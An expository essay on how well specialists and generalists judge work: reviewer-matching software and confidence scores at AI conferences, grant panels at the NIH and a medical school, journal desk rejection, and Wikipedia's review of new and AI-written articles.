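Two systems from 2026, both from East China Normal University, are designed to correct particular errors in the scores. A researcher who mostly works on information retrieval may once have co-authored a paper on graph learning. Software that goes by her single closest paper will rank her highly for every submission about graphs. *RATE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to pull keywords from each of her recent papers and combine them into one profile, keeping repeats so that the topics she writes about most often dominate.

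To test the system, they emailed researchers and collected 1,055 ratings of the researchers' familiarity with recent AI papers. They averaged results over these ratings and those of Stelmakh and colleagues. RATE put 77.4% of pairs in the right order, compared with 75.2% for the best earlier method and 71.5% for TPMS. In a blind comparison of suggested reviewers for 100 papers, human experts preferred RATE's list 44% of the time and the best earlier method's list 12% of the time. The other 44% were ties.

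General-purpose language models did much worse when Liu and colleagues simply asked them to score each match, putting only about 60% of pairs in the right order. Some of that shortfall may come from ties, since a model earns no credit for a pair if it gives both reviewers the same score. But a tie also doesn't help a conference choose between two plausible reviewers.

*MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different error, the choice of a reviewer who shares a paper's vocabulary but can't judge its main contribution. For example, if a paper introduces a new training algorithm and tests it on a standard benchmark, an expert on the benchmark may be unable to judge the algorithm. MERIT starts from a list of three to six kinds of expertise that a paper calls for, with one or two marked as core. The team used these lists to train a small language model to decide whether a reviewer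 is suitable. To count as suitable, a reviewer must have published work that covers at least one core item and one other. The team then used this model's decisions to train a faster system that can rank reviewers for a whole conference.

The small model agreed with researchers' own ratings of their suitability 71.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the best of the larger models that the team prompted without such training. The most lenient of the larger models, Qwen3.5-Plus with a simple prompt, approved 96% of the suitable reviewers, but only about half of the people it approved were suitable, and each wrong approval could assign a paper to someone who can't judge it.

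MERIT ranked 77.8% of pairs correctly and RATE 76.9% on the same test. An improvement of less than a point, on ratings from fewer than 500 people, is weak evidence of progress. The progress since 2023 looks clearer in the data from Stelmakh and colleagues, where TPMS ranks 71.9% of pairs correctly, RATE 80.1% and MERIT 81.6%, though even MERIT gets nearly one pair in five wrong.

Yang and colleagues tested only the ranking, and left out workload, availability and shortages of expertise. In the invented example, even a perfect algorithm would find only one reviewer with a reasonable grasp of privacy. With accurate scores, the organizers would at least know that they need to recruit another.

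### Do reviewers know when they are out of their depth?

After papers are assigned, a conference can also look for bad matches by asking reviewers how confident they are in their evaluations. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, uses a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 means the reviewer is absolutely certain that her evaluation is correct and knows the related literature very well. A 2 means it is "quite likely" that she failed to understand central parts of the paper. In principle, an organizer could discount reviews marked 1 or 2, or find someone else to read those papers.

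This works only if the confidence scores are meaningful. Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025), in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, compared the scores with the text of about 34,000 reviews, most from ICLR and the rest from language processing conferences. The average confidence score was 3.7. Average review length rose steadily with confidence, from 239 words at a score of 1 to 511 at a score of 5.

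The topics of reviewers' doubts also varied with their confidence. Wu and colleagues used software to find hedged sentences, in which a reviewer expresses doubt, and sort them by topic. In the least confident reviews, 27% of the topics in these sentences concerned clarity and 22% soundness, meaning whether the methods and claims hold up. In the most confident reviews, 18% concerned clarity and 27% soundness. Reviewers who are unsure of the subject may comment on the writing because they can still judge it. Or badly written papers may make reviewers both less confident and more likely to complain about the writing.

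The rate of hedging barely changed with reviewers' confidence. By the study's averages, hedged sentences made up about 17% of the least confident reviews and 19% of the most confident. The most confident reviews contained more hedged sentences, five on average against two, but they were also more than twice as long. One reviewer who claimed absolute certainty filled most of the review with questions about how the method worked. Organizers would have difficulty identifying uncertain reviewers by their cautious wording.

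More confident reviewers tend to give slightly harsher verdicts. In Wu and colleagues' data, each extra point of confidence was associated with about 11% lower odds of acceptance, after controlling for the topics the reviewer raised. Hedged comments were 61% negative at the lowest confidence and 71% negative at the highest. In *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction*, Sun and Kejriwal analyzed 4,332 reviews from ICLR 2019 and found that confident reviewers gave scores further from the middle of the scale. The correlation was only 0.15, so confidence accounts for about 2% of the variation in how extreme the scores were.

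One possible reason is that specialists find more faults. A reviewer who doesn't know the field may miss a paper's flaws and give it a middling score, much as a patent examiner without time to search may find no reason to refuse an application. But an obvious mistake could also make a reviewer more confident in rejecting a paper. These studies compare different reviewers on different papers, so they can't separate these two explanations.

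Wu and colleagues conclude that the match between scores and text shows that confidence scores are reliable and makes a convincing case that peer review is fair. Their data don't support that much, because the study didn't check whether confident reviewers were right more often than the others. A reviewer who wrote a long, detailed review about the soundness of a method and felt certain of it would count as consistent even if she was entirely mistaken. To test accuracy, researchers would need papers with known errors, so that they could compare the number each reviewer caught with her stated confidence.

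Low scores are probably still worth acting on, since a reviewer who understood a paper has little reason to say she missed central parts of it. High scores are harder to use because the reviewers most likely to cause trouble don't realize what they are missing, so they won't give themselves low scores. For example, the information theorist who receives the social network paper might recognize half the vocabulary and give herself a 4.

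### Useless words, better ratings

An organizer who can't rely on reviewers' confidence might judge the reviews directly. Conferences already do this to give out awards for good reviewing, and researchers do it to test ways to improve peer review. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial at NeurIPS 2022, another large machine learning conference, that tested whether a review's length alone can sway these ratings.

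The researchers took ten real reviews, each of a different paper, and made a padded version of each. They repeated the summary in other sections, spelled out the answers to multiple-choice questions, turned the headings on the form into introductory sentences and copied in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding any information about the paper's merits. They then recruited 458 people who had reviewed or overseen reviews for the conference, and gave each person one of the ten papers with either its original review or the padded one.

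On a seven-point scale, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. If you picked one rating of each version at random, the padded version's would be higher 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. Raters who had overseen other reviewers also scored the padded versions higher, by 0.39 points. All the raters scored four separate qualities on five-point scales. Padding helped most with how well the review covered the required points, where it added 0.83, and least with how well the reviewer seemed to understand the paper, where it added 0.25. A rater might reasonably have thought that a review covered more because it included the abstract, but text copied from the paper was no evidence that the reviewer had understood the rest.

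Length is a surface cue, and the trial shows that specialists also rely on such cues when they judge someone else's review. Goldberg and colleagues chose raters whose own publications were close to the papers in question. The raters had the paper in front of them, although they had not reviewed it themselves. The trial can't show whether generalists would rely on surface cues more, because it had no generalists for comparison. The raters were volunteers who knew that their ratings had no consequences, and they might have read more carefully if a prize had depended on the result.

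The ratings were also noisy. In a larger part of the study, with 9,870 real reviews, two people rating the same pair of reviews disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Knowing the paper well doesn't guarantee a fair rating either, since authors scored reviews that favored their own paper 1.4 points higher than comparable reviews that recommended rejection.

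Ratings of reviews do partly reflect their substance. Goldberg and colleagues describe an older experiment in which a medical journal sent reviewers a made-up manuscript with deliberate flaws and editors rated the reviews. The ratings rose somewhat with the number of flaws a reviewer reported. A long review from someone who found real problems deserves its high rating. But length is a problem when it takes little effort to produce, and language models have made long reviews very easy to write. In a later summary of the trial, Goldberg and colleagues warn that the bias toward longer reviews could distort studies of how well AI performs in peer review. If people rate long AI-written reviews above short human ones, the difference may be partly due to length.

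### More papers, and a video with each

Language models have also made papers easier to write. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions at its two previous editions. For the 2027 edition, the public list *STOC 2027 Submissions* showed 1,665 in November 2026. Major artificial intelligence conferences are larger still, with over ten thousand papers per cycle according to Yang and colleagues.

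Growth like this makes bad matches more likely even if the software improves. Suppose ten people at a conference know a subfield well, and each can review six papers. Together they can write 60 reviews, enough to give 20 papers three reviews each. If 40 papers in the subfield arrive the next year, half of the 120 reviews must come from people outside it, unless the ten specialists double their workload or the conference finds more specialists. The people who submitted the extra papers might be able to help with reviewing, but only if they know the subject.

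STOC's program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules, an author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each must come with a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

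The limit of five papers restrains the most prolific authors, and public names give everyone a reason not to submit work they would be embarrassed to defend. The video could help reviewers because someone from a neighboring subfield may follow a spoken account of the main idea more easily than 50 pages of proof, and an author who doesn't understand the paper may find it hard to explain. But a famous name or a confident speaker could also sway a reviewer who can't follow the proof, and a polished talk might make a weak paper seem better, much as copied abstracts did for the padded reviews.

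## Grant panels and journal editors: what outsiders miss and what insiders distort

Conference organizers look for the specialist closest to a paper's topic, assuming she is the best judge of the paper. She probably knows the most about the topic, but she may also be the author's friend or rival, or her own funding may depend on the topic staying in fashion. Several studies of this mix of knowledge and self-interest come from medicine, where panels of scientists score grant proposals and journal editors reject most of the manuscripts they receive.

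### Knowledge and favoritism at the NIH

Committees of scientists score research grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li asked whether committee members judge work in their own area more accurately, more generously or both.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. But a scientist whom several reviewers cite is probably a good one, so simply comparing cited and uncited applicants would mistake merit for favoritism. To avoid this, Li uses the difference between permanent committee members, who serve for years and have more influence, and temporary ones. Suppose two permanent members have cited one applicant, and two temporary members have cited another. In the online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li shows that such applicants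 were of statistically similar quality. If the first applicant still does better, the likely reason is that the reviewers who cited her have more influence.

To separate knowledge from favoritism, Li also needed a measure of each project's quality, and used one based on later citations. In simplified form, her model is

chance of funding = a × quality + b × closeness + c × (quality × closeness).

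The b term is favoritism, a bonus that applicants close to the reviewers get regardless of quality. The c term is information, which makes decisions follow quality more closely when reviewers know the area. Invented scores for two proposals show the difference.

| Invented scores out of 10 | Weak proposal | Strong proposal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Close reviewer, favoritism only | 6 | 7 | 1 |
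| Close reviewer, better information only | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Close reviewer, both | 5 | 8 | 3 |

With favoritism alone, a weak proposal from a familiar applicant gets the same score, 6, as a strong one from a stranger. Better information widens the gap between weak and strong proposals. In signal detection terms, this is an improvement in discrimination, whereas favoritism moves the threshold.

Li found that NIH reviewers were both better informed about projects in their own area and more biased toward them. In a draft of *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) wrote that the benefits of expertise "tend to dominate" the costs of bias. The published version has "weakly dominate", which in economics means that the benefits are at least as large as the costs. On that evidence, a funder that replaced reviewers from a project's own area with impartial outsiders could choose worse projects.

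Favoritism may also do harm that wouldn't show up in a comparison of funding decisions. In *When the experts are biased*, Love reports Li's concern that researchers who expect bias against their field or institution will put less effort into their work and their applications. Li also told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural college might see that a field is clubby and never enter it.

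### Specialists who give lower scores

At the NIH, being close to the reviewers helped an applicant. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found the opposite when they took over part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition invited research ideas on endocrine disease, which affects the body's hormones, and drew 150 proposals of about six pages each. The team recruited 142 evaluators from the school's faculty. About a third had published on endocrine disease, a third had only co-authored with someone who had, and a third had no link to it. All were accomplished researchers, with an average of 101 publications.

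Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without seeing the applicants' names or talking to other evaluators. To measure how far each proposal's topic was from the evaluator's own work, the team had a librarian tag the proposals with terms from the standard index of medical research. The team compared those tags with the ones on the evaluator's papers.

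Evaluators who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. On a finer measure of distance, the most distant evaluators scored proposals about 1.1 points higher than the closest ones, or 0.86 points higher after adjusting for how strict each evaluator was overall. That is a large difference, given that scores typically differed from the average by 2.6 points.

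The more confident conference reviewers may have been harsher only because they were reading worse papers, but random assignment rules out that explanation for the difference between distant evaluators and specialists. The distant evaluators were consistently more generous, and their scores varied no more than the specialists' did. If ignorance only made people guess more wildly, their scores would vary more but have the same average.

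### Why harsher scores could be knowledge or bias

Boudreau and colleagues think the specialists saw more faults. A medical researcher from any field can often see a proposal's promise but may miss its problems. For example, any of them can see why restoring insulin production would help people with diabetes, but perhaps only someone who has worked with the proposed strain of mice knows that their diabetes often clears up by itself.

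The specialists might instead have wanted to hold back competitors or protect a theory they favored. If so, they should have been especially hard on the proposals closest to their own work, or on those that were both close and new. Boudreau and colleagues found that scores fell steadily with closeness, with no extra drop in either case. Senior and junior evaluators behaved alike, as did men and women. Names were hidden, which also made it harder to act on personal grudges.

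These checks make rivalry less likely, but specialists could also be harsher for more innocent reasons. A specialist who has read twenty proposals about the same hormone may find the next one dull, or hold her own field to a higher standard than other people's. Her scores would then be generally lower without being any more accurate. Telling these possibilities apart would require knowing which proposals were actually good, which the study did not measure.

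There is one indirect sign that the closest evaluators discriminated better between proposals. When the researchers re-ranked the proposals using only those evaluators' scores, proposals moved by an average of 32 places out of 150. Some of that movement is bound to be noise, since rankings from fewer people vary more. But when the researchers removed part of the noise from the specialists' scores, the two rankings differed even more among the best proposals. This suggests that the specialists were responding to something the wider group had missed, though it doesn't prove that they were right.

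Whatever the cause, the gap is a problem for any funder that compares scores from different people. By the study's lower estimate, an evaluator closer to the topic than 90% of the others would score a proposal about 0.7 points lower than an evaluator more distant than 90% would. Because of this gap, a proposal scored by specialists could lose to one scored by outsiders. Boudreau and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for each evaluator's usual severity and distance from the topic.

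Evaluators who see each other's scores may also be influenced more by harsh ones than by generous ones. In *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts*, 369 evaluators judged 97 projects and could revise their scores after seeing other people's. They were more likely to lower their scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing better ones. It made no measurable difference whether the other scores came from people in fields similar to their own. One severe specialist could therefore lower a whole panel's scores, whether or not she had found a real fault.

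### New ideas fared badly with everyone

In a study by Boudreau and colleagues, outsiders marked down the most novel proposals about as much as specialists did, so swapping one group for the other would not have helped those proposals. The study measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its index-term pairs that had never appeared together in the published medical literature. Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals.

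The researchers assigned evaluators at random but could not do the same with novelty, so they compared proposals of similar length, topic and authorship, all from the host university. They interpret the lower scores for novel proposals as a sign that people misread new ideas because they view them through what they already know. But highly novel projects may also fail more often, in which case lower scores would be reasonable. If the scores do reflect misjudgment, averaging more opinions won't correct it, because nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

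### Why closeness helped at the NIH and hurt at the medical school

Li measured closeness by whether reviewers had cited an applicant, and Boudreau and colleagues measured it by whether evaluators had worked on a proposal's topic. The NIH reviewers also knew who the applicants were and discussed the applications in committee, while the medical school's evaluators worked alone and saw no names. A scientist could easily judge proposals in her own subject harshly and still favor colleagues she admires.

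If so, hiding names should remove much of the favoritism and keep most of the knowledge, though neither study tested this directly. Hiding names would work less well in a small field, where a specialist can often guess who wrote a proposal from the idea alone. It also removes some useful information, since a scientist's record is evidence of whether she can finish what she proposes. The medical school asked only for ideas, so its evaluators needed that evidence less than an NIH committee deciding who will run a laboratory for several years.

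### Fourteen rejected papers

Journal editors often decide alone and quickly. University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends top science journals* reports that editors at *Science* turned down about 80% of submissions before any reviewer saw them. This form of triage is called *desk rejection*, and the editor doing it is often not a specialist in the paper's subject.

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero studied what editors and reviewers miss by following 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals published 62 of them, and another 757 later came out elsewhere. The three journals had rejected all 14 of the papers that were later cited most, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. Bloom (2014) notes in *Peer review and gatekeeping* that Siler and colleagues took this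 as a sign that journals have trouble with exceptional or unconventional work.

The figures are less damning than they sound, because the journals accepted so few papers. Had they drawn 62 of the 819 published papers by lottery, they would have picked about one of the top 14 on average, and none a third of the time. Editors also desk-rejected 772 of the 1,008 manuscripts, or 77%, so we would expect them to desk-reject about 11 of any 14. The study is therefore weak evidence that editors were biased against future hits, and no evidence that they could spot them. Over the whole range, though, papers with more favorable reviews generally went on to earn more citations.

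Later citations are also a poor test of whether a rejection was a mistake. Bloom, then executive editor of *The BMJ*, says its editors don't try to predict citations. They look for papers that could change clinical practice and interest a broad readership. A fine laboratory study may collect thousands of citations and still be wrong for a journal that family doctors read. Authors may also have improved a paper after its rejection, so the version people cited was slightly different from the one the editor saw. A famous journal also brings its papers extra readers, which can make its choices look better than they were.

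That last problem also affects a more favorable result from ecology. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (2018) used questionnaires and reported that only 3.8% of rejected papers later earned more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. The rejected papers were probably mostly weaker, but they also didn't reach those journals' readers.

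Bloom distinguishes two questions that complaints about peer review often confuse. Specialists in the same area should judge whether a study's methods support its conclusions, but editors routinely decide for themselves whether it will matter to their journal's readers. The closest specialist may well be worse than a generalist at judging whether a study will matter to readers, since she already finds the topic interesting and they may not.

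### Guessing the journal from the idea

Experts in a field may struggle with such questions too. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, tested how well people can judge a research idea from a short description. They had a language model reduce 120 recent management articles to pitches of 120 to 150 words each, leaving out the findings and the journal's name. Raters sorted the pitches into four levels of quality, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the standing of the article's journal. Each level had 30 pitches, so guessing would score 25%.

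The 48 experts, all editors or editorial board members at leading management journals, were right 36.2% of the time on average. Their accuracy had almost no correlation with their self-rated familiarity with a pitch's topic (0.01) or with their confidence (0.06). The conference studies had no right answers to check confidence against.

Gong and colleagues also recruited junior researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdocs. They report that the juniors averaged 25.3%, no better than guessing, or 31.7% after dropping those who spent less than a minute per pitch on average. The difference fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.066). The study lists 175 junior raters before the cut and 174 after it, but removing one person from a group that large can't raise its average by more than six points. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the comparison is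 weak evidence that haste makes raters less accurate. Even with correct figures, people who choose to rush may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how much they care about the task.

The experts may be able to recognize a good idea despite their low score. Journals accept or reject finished papers, so a clever idea with poor data may end up in a minor journal. The answer key also includes the journals' mistakes. If Siler and colleagues' 14 papers had been in a test like this, a rater who saw their promise might have lost points for it.

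Still, the pitches contained information that the experts didn't use. Gong and colleagues trained four language models on 4,479 earlier pitches, labeled by the standing of the journals that published them, and they got 55 to 59% of the test pitches right. Eleven leading models from early 2026 without that training averaged 31%. The trained models may have learned what makes an idea good, or only which subjects and phrases top journals have tended to publish.

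## Wikipedia's reviewers of new articles

Volunteers who review drafts for English Wikipedia cover a wider range of subjects than management journal editors who rate research ideas. On the same day, a reviewer might see drafts about a World War I soldier, a children's television special from the 1980s, a South African band and an Indian village. *Accept, decline, postpone* (Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, 2014) gives these examples and describes the reviewers as experts on Wikipedia's policy rather than on the subjects of the drafts.

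### The path of a new article

An established editor can publish an article without anyone's approval. Readers can see it at once, and it joins the queue for *new pages patrol*, where volunteers look for spam, paid promotion, attack pages and topics that don't belong in an encyclopedia. Since late 2016, only administrators and editors with a special permission have been able to mark a page as reviewed. Kudpung, a longtime coordinator of the patrol, writes in *NPP* that reviewers need to know Wikipedia's policies nearly as well as administrators do. In 2018, fewer than a tenth of the people with the permission did 90% of the reviewing.

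Newcomers must submit a draft to *Articles for Creation*. A volunteer first checks it for serious violations such as copied text, then considers whether the topic qualifies for an article, and finally whether the draft is neutral enough. The reviewer can accept, decline or reject the draft, as Samwalton9-WMF (2025), an employee of the Wikimedia Foundation, explains in *How has the reviewer workload … changed over time?* An author can revise and resubmit a declined draft, but can't resubmit a rejected one.

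Before removing a published article, editors normally debate it for seven days and look for a consensus. *Speedy deletion* skips the debate. Wikipedia's policy, *Criteria for speedy deletion*, reserves it for pages with no practical chance of surviving a discussion.

| Procedure | Who decides | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Articles for Creation | One experienced volunteer | Accept, decline or reject the draft |
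| New pages patrol | One authorized reviewer | Mark as reviewed, tag for repair or deletion, or leave in the queue |
| Speedy deletion | One administrator, after anyone has tagged the page | Delete at once or remove the tag |
| Deletion discussion | Whoever joins the debate | Keep or delete |

### Knowing the policy but not the subject

Many of the hard decisions concern *notability*, Wikipedia's test of whether a topic should have its own article. The general guideline requires significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the topic. Some fields also have their own rules. A musician qualifies with two albums from a mainstream record company, and an academic journal qualifies with an official impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite it). Schneider and colleagues note that reviewers unfamiliar with a field may not know its special rule and may see only that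 a draft fails the general guideline.

One author complained that a reviewer had declined an article for inadequate references, although all the references were to medical journals. The author asked for a new reviewer on the discussion page of Wikipedia's medical editors, and someone there accepted the article within an hour without changing any references. Reviewers twice declined a draft about an Emmy-winning television show from the 1980s, and the article came out 15 months after its author had started it. Reviewers often judge only what a draft contains, because searching for better sources takes time and most poorly sourced drafts are about hopeless topics.

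Schneider and colleagues conclude that rejecting a draft is also the safest choice for the reviewer. Other experienced editors may publicly criticize a reviewer who accepts a bad draft, while complaints about wrongly declining a good one usually come from newcomers. So a hurried Wikipedia reviewer may well lean toward wrongful rejection, whereas a hurried patent examiner, for whom granting is easier, leans toward wrongful acceptance.

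### The undecided queue of 2017

A volunteer on new pages patrol can also open an article, make no decision and move on to an easier one. In 2017, nearly 22,000 articles were waiting for review. About 1,180 new ones arrived each day, so the queue held almost 19 days' worth of new articles.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia but lets volunteers set the site's rules, analyzed the queue that year and described the backlog as a collection of "time-consuming judgment calls". Its examples were articles on Earl Edgar, a composer from Bahrain, and the women's handball league of Luxembourg. A reviewer considering Edgar may need to know which Bahraini newspapers are independent, and some of the coverage may be in Arabic. Reports on the handball league could be in French, German or Luxembourgish, and the reviewer must also decide how much coverage is enough for a league in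 such a small country.

Reviewers had edited 28.3% of April's articles without deciding on them. The Foundation therefore held that more generalist reviewers would not clear the queue, because they would skip the same articles as the existing ones did.

That argument depends on how much the reviewers' knowledge overlaps. Suppose that 1,000 articles arrive each day and 50 of them require knowledge that no generalist has. The pile then grows by 50 a day, however many generalists join. Now suppose that each reviewer has a 10% chance of knowing enough about any one of the 50, regardless of what the others know. After ten reviewers have looked at an article, the chance that at least one could decide it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. After twenty, it is about 88%. More volunteers would help in this second case, although most of their readings would not lead to a decision. These numbers are invented,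 and the 28.3% figure fits either case.

The Foundation suggested removing undecided articles from the queue after a set time and connecting reviewers with subject experts. Skipping an article differs from *deferral*, which means handing an item to another judge, because a reviewer who skips doesn't hand the article to anyone in particular. With a link to experts, she could have sent the handball article to someone who follows the sport. The medical editors settled the draft within an hour, which is encouraging, but subject experts on Wikipedia are also volunteers and may not answer.

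Reviewers objected to the proposals, and many had long wanted to stop brand-new accounts from publishing articles directly instead. Kudpung recalls that an expiry date in 2007 let unchecked pages slip into the encyclopedia after 30 days, at a time when spammers often exploited the weak reviewing. When review expires for articles that readers can already see, the articles reviewers can't judge are accepted by default. This most benefits people whose articles are tedious to check.

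After the reviewers announced that they would impose their proposed limit themselves, the Foundation agreed to a six-month trial, and the community made the limit permanent in 2018. An account now needs ten edits and four days' standing before its owner can publish an article directly. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that editors confirmed this rule in August 2026 but changed the four days to run from the first edit instead of from registration. Kudpung's account of what followed the crisis mentions neither an expiry date nor a link to experts.

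Kudpung also reports that in 2018 reviewers cut the queue almost to a single day's intake. The limit on new accounts partly explains why fewer articles arrived, but reviewers still had to deal with thousands of old ones. The Foundation was probably too pessimistic about what generalists could do with enough effort. However, Kudpung doesn't say how many of their decisions were right, and a reviewer can shorten a queue by guessing. The limit also moved some of the work to Articles for Creation, whose reviewers face the same hard questions about notability.

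### The draft about Donna Strickland

On October 2, 2018, Donna Strickland, a laser physicist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics. She had no Wikipedia article that morning. The Daily Beast's *Nobel Laureate Donna Strickland Judged Not Famous Enough for Wikipedia Page* reported that Gérard Mourou, who shared the prize for the same work, already had one.

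Someone had submitted a draft about her in March. A reviewer declined it on May 23 because its subject was "not yet shown to meet notability guidelines". The draft cited four major scientific awards and her time as president of the Optical Society. Fortune's *How We Can All Fix Wikipedia's Lack of Female Representation* (2018) attributed the decision to ignorance, suggesting that the reviewer had not understood what these credentials meant.

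The Signpost (2018), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, published a defense of the reviewer. People post many biographies that cite the subject's own organization as proof of notability, and reviewers routinely decline them and ask for independent sources. By this account, the Strickland draft was another poorly sourced biography, and the reviewer handled it in the usual way. The draft's author didn't take up an offer of help, and no other editor improved the draft.

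The defense is sound if the general guideline was the right one to apply. But Wikipedia has a separate guideline for academics, which The Signpost's own article describes as an alternative to the general one. Under that guideline, a person who has held the top post of a major academic society can qualify without any press coverage. Strickland was the Optical Society's president in 2013 and had been a fellow since 2008, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professor Donna Strickland awarded CAE Honorary Fellowship*.

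The academic guideline lets editors rely on a society's own publications to confirm who its president was, but not to establish that the society is a major one. A physicist would know that the Optical Society is major. A generalist would have to look it up, and she would have little reason to unless she remembered that the academic guideline makes the society's standing matter. The decline was therefore defensible under the general guideline and probably wrong under the academic one. It matches the error that Schneider and colleagues described four years earlier, in which a reviewer applies the general rule correctly without realizing that the field has its own. The notice alone doesn't show whether this reviewer considered the academic guideline.

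The Signpost also published a call to change the academic guideline to prevent a repeat. That would help only if reviewers used the revised guideline. A prompt in the review software might help more. For example, reviewers could mark whether a draft is about an academic and, if so, see a list of the achievements that count.

A better guideline or a better-informed reviewer would not fix every such omission. Quartz's *Wikipedia has a problem with sexism. So does the media* argues that gender bias in journalism was part of the problem. When a reviewer must look for independent coverage, a woman whom reporters have ignored will look less notable than a man they have written about, even to a specialist who follows the general guideline. This case is famous only because of the prize, so it can't show how often reviewers wrongly decline drafts about scientists.

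### Wrong tags and lost newcomers

A wrong speedy deletion can do more damage than a wrong decline because the article disappears and only an administrator can restore it. Geiger and Ford, in *Participation in Wikipedia's Article Deletion Processes*, counted the reasons administrators gave for deleting pages between June 2007 and January 2011. About half of all deleted articles went through the speedy procedure. The most common reason for speedy deletion, at 38.47%, was that the article gave no indication of its subject's importance. Advertising, vandalism and nonsense together made up 19.05%.

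So administrators acting alone removed twice as many pages for seeming unimportant as for those three more obvious faults combined. Geiger and Ford call unimportance a more subjective reason than the others. They did not check whether the decisions were right, so their figures show where errors could easily occur but not how many did.

Reviewers can contradict one another. Schneider and colleagues followed a draft biography that one reviewer tagged for speedy deletion because it did not claim that its subject was important. Another reviewer removed the tag within minutes. More than three years later the draft was still unpublished, and its reviewers had noted its flaws without changing the content. Wikipedia's *Field guide to proper speedy deletion* warns that wrong tags make extra work for other volunteers, and that wrong deletions damage relations and can lead to a formal appeal. Anyone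 can place a tag, including people without permission to approve new pages.

Wikipedia can also lose future volunteers when reviewers make mistakes. About one new editor in three creates an article immediately after registering, so a deletion or decline may be the first response a newcomer gets. Schneider and colleagues measured newcomers' success by the number of articles per new author still in the encyclopedia 30 days after publication. That number fell clearly in February 2011. Newcomers' use of Articles for Creation rose sharply that year, and the researchers concluded that review before publication had made newcomers less productive.

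They first suspected that reviews were too slow, but 65.5% took less than a day. They found stronger evidence that drafts are too hard to find. Search engines didn't index drafts and articles didn't link to them, so fewer people found and improved drafts than articles published directly. A physicist who noticed a two-line article on Strickland could have added a source in a minute. The procedure also confused newcomers, and 29.4% of their older drafts had never reached a reviewer.

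The evidence that draft review itself drives people away is weaker. According to the study, the fall in surviving articles came in February 2011, but newcomers' drafts only began to rise sharply in the middle of that year, so something else may have caused at least part of the fall. People who choose to write a draft may also differ from those who publish directly. The later trial is a better test because it barred all new accounts from publishing directly. Kudpung reports that the Foundation found no harm to editor retention and no significant loss of suitable articles. Kudpung had campaigned for the limit, but the Foundation had long resisted it and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the trial's success.

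### More drafts in 2025

By 2025, reviewers feared that they were getting more AI-written drafts than they could handle. To check, Samwalton9-WMF counted the notes that Wikipedia's software automatically leaves when someone submits or reviews a draft. In the first ten months of 2025, monthly submissions were about 23% above the earlier average, and reviewers completed about 25% more reviews. The share of drafts they accepted did not change noticeably.

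Many of the extra submissions were repeat attempts. The number of different drafts rose by only about 13%, which implies roughly 9% more submissions per draft. Each attempt takes reviewer time, so the 23% rise in submissions is the better measure of the extra work, though the 13% rise in drafts better reflects how much more people were writing.

The steady acceptance rate is some evidence that the new drafts weren't mostly careless AI text, since reviewers would probably have accepted a smaller share of those. But the count left out drafts that administrators deleted without a formal review, which probably include the worst AI drafts. Reviewers might also have missed faults in well-written AI text and accepted it, so the rate could have stayed steady even if the drafts got worse.

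In the same data, the acceptance rate rose from about 16% to about 31% in November 2023, when volunteers held a drive to clear the backlog. Reviewers explained that during a drive people are keener to tackle long or complicated drafts, including good ones that have sat untouched for a while. If so, the drafts that reviewers usually avoid are better than average, and good but difficult drafts wait longer for review. But people who are rushing to clear a queue may also accept drafts they would normally decline. Counting how many of the drafts accepted during the drive were later deleted by other editors would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

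### Deleting articles that look AI-written

In August 2025 English Wikipedia began letting administrators delete an AI-generated article without the usual discussion if it met certain conditions, 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported. One was wording that a chatbot had plainly addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* gives the reason for this condition, which is that someone who leaves such a phrase in place can't even have proofread the text. The other was a citation that was clearly wrong, because the source didn't exist or had nothing to do with the subject, like a paper about beetles in an article on computer science.

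A generalist can check all of this in a minute or two without knowing the subject. These surface cues are unusually good because a careful human author would hardly ever leave them. Wikipedia's editors also list weaker, stylistic signs of AI writing, including curly quotation marks and words like "breathtaking", but under the deletion rule these should not be the sole basis for a decision, according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*. Plenty of people write that way too. The rule therefore keeps wrongful deletions rare, but it misses any AI text whose author has deleted the obvious phrases.

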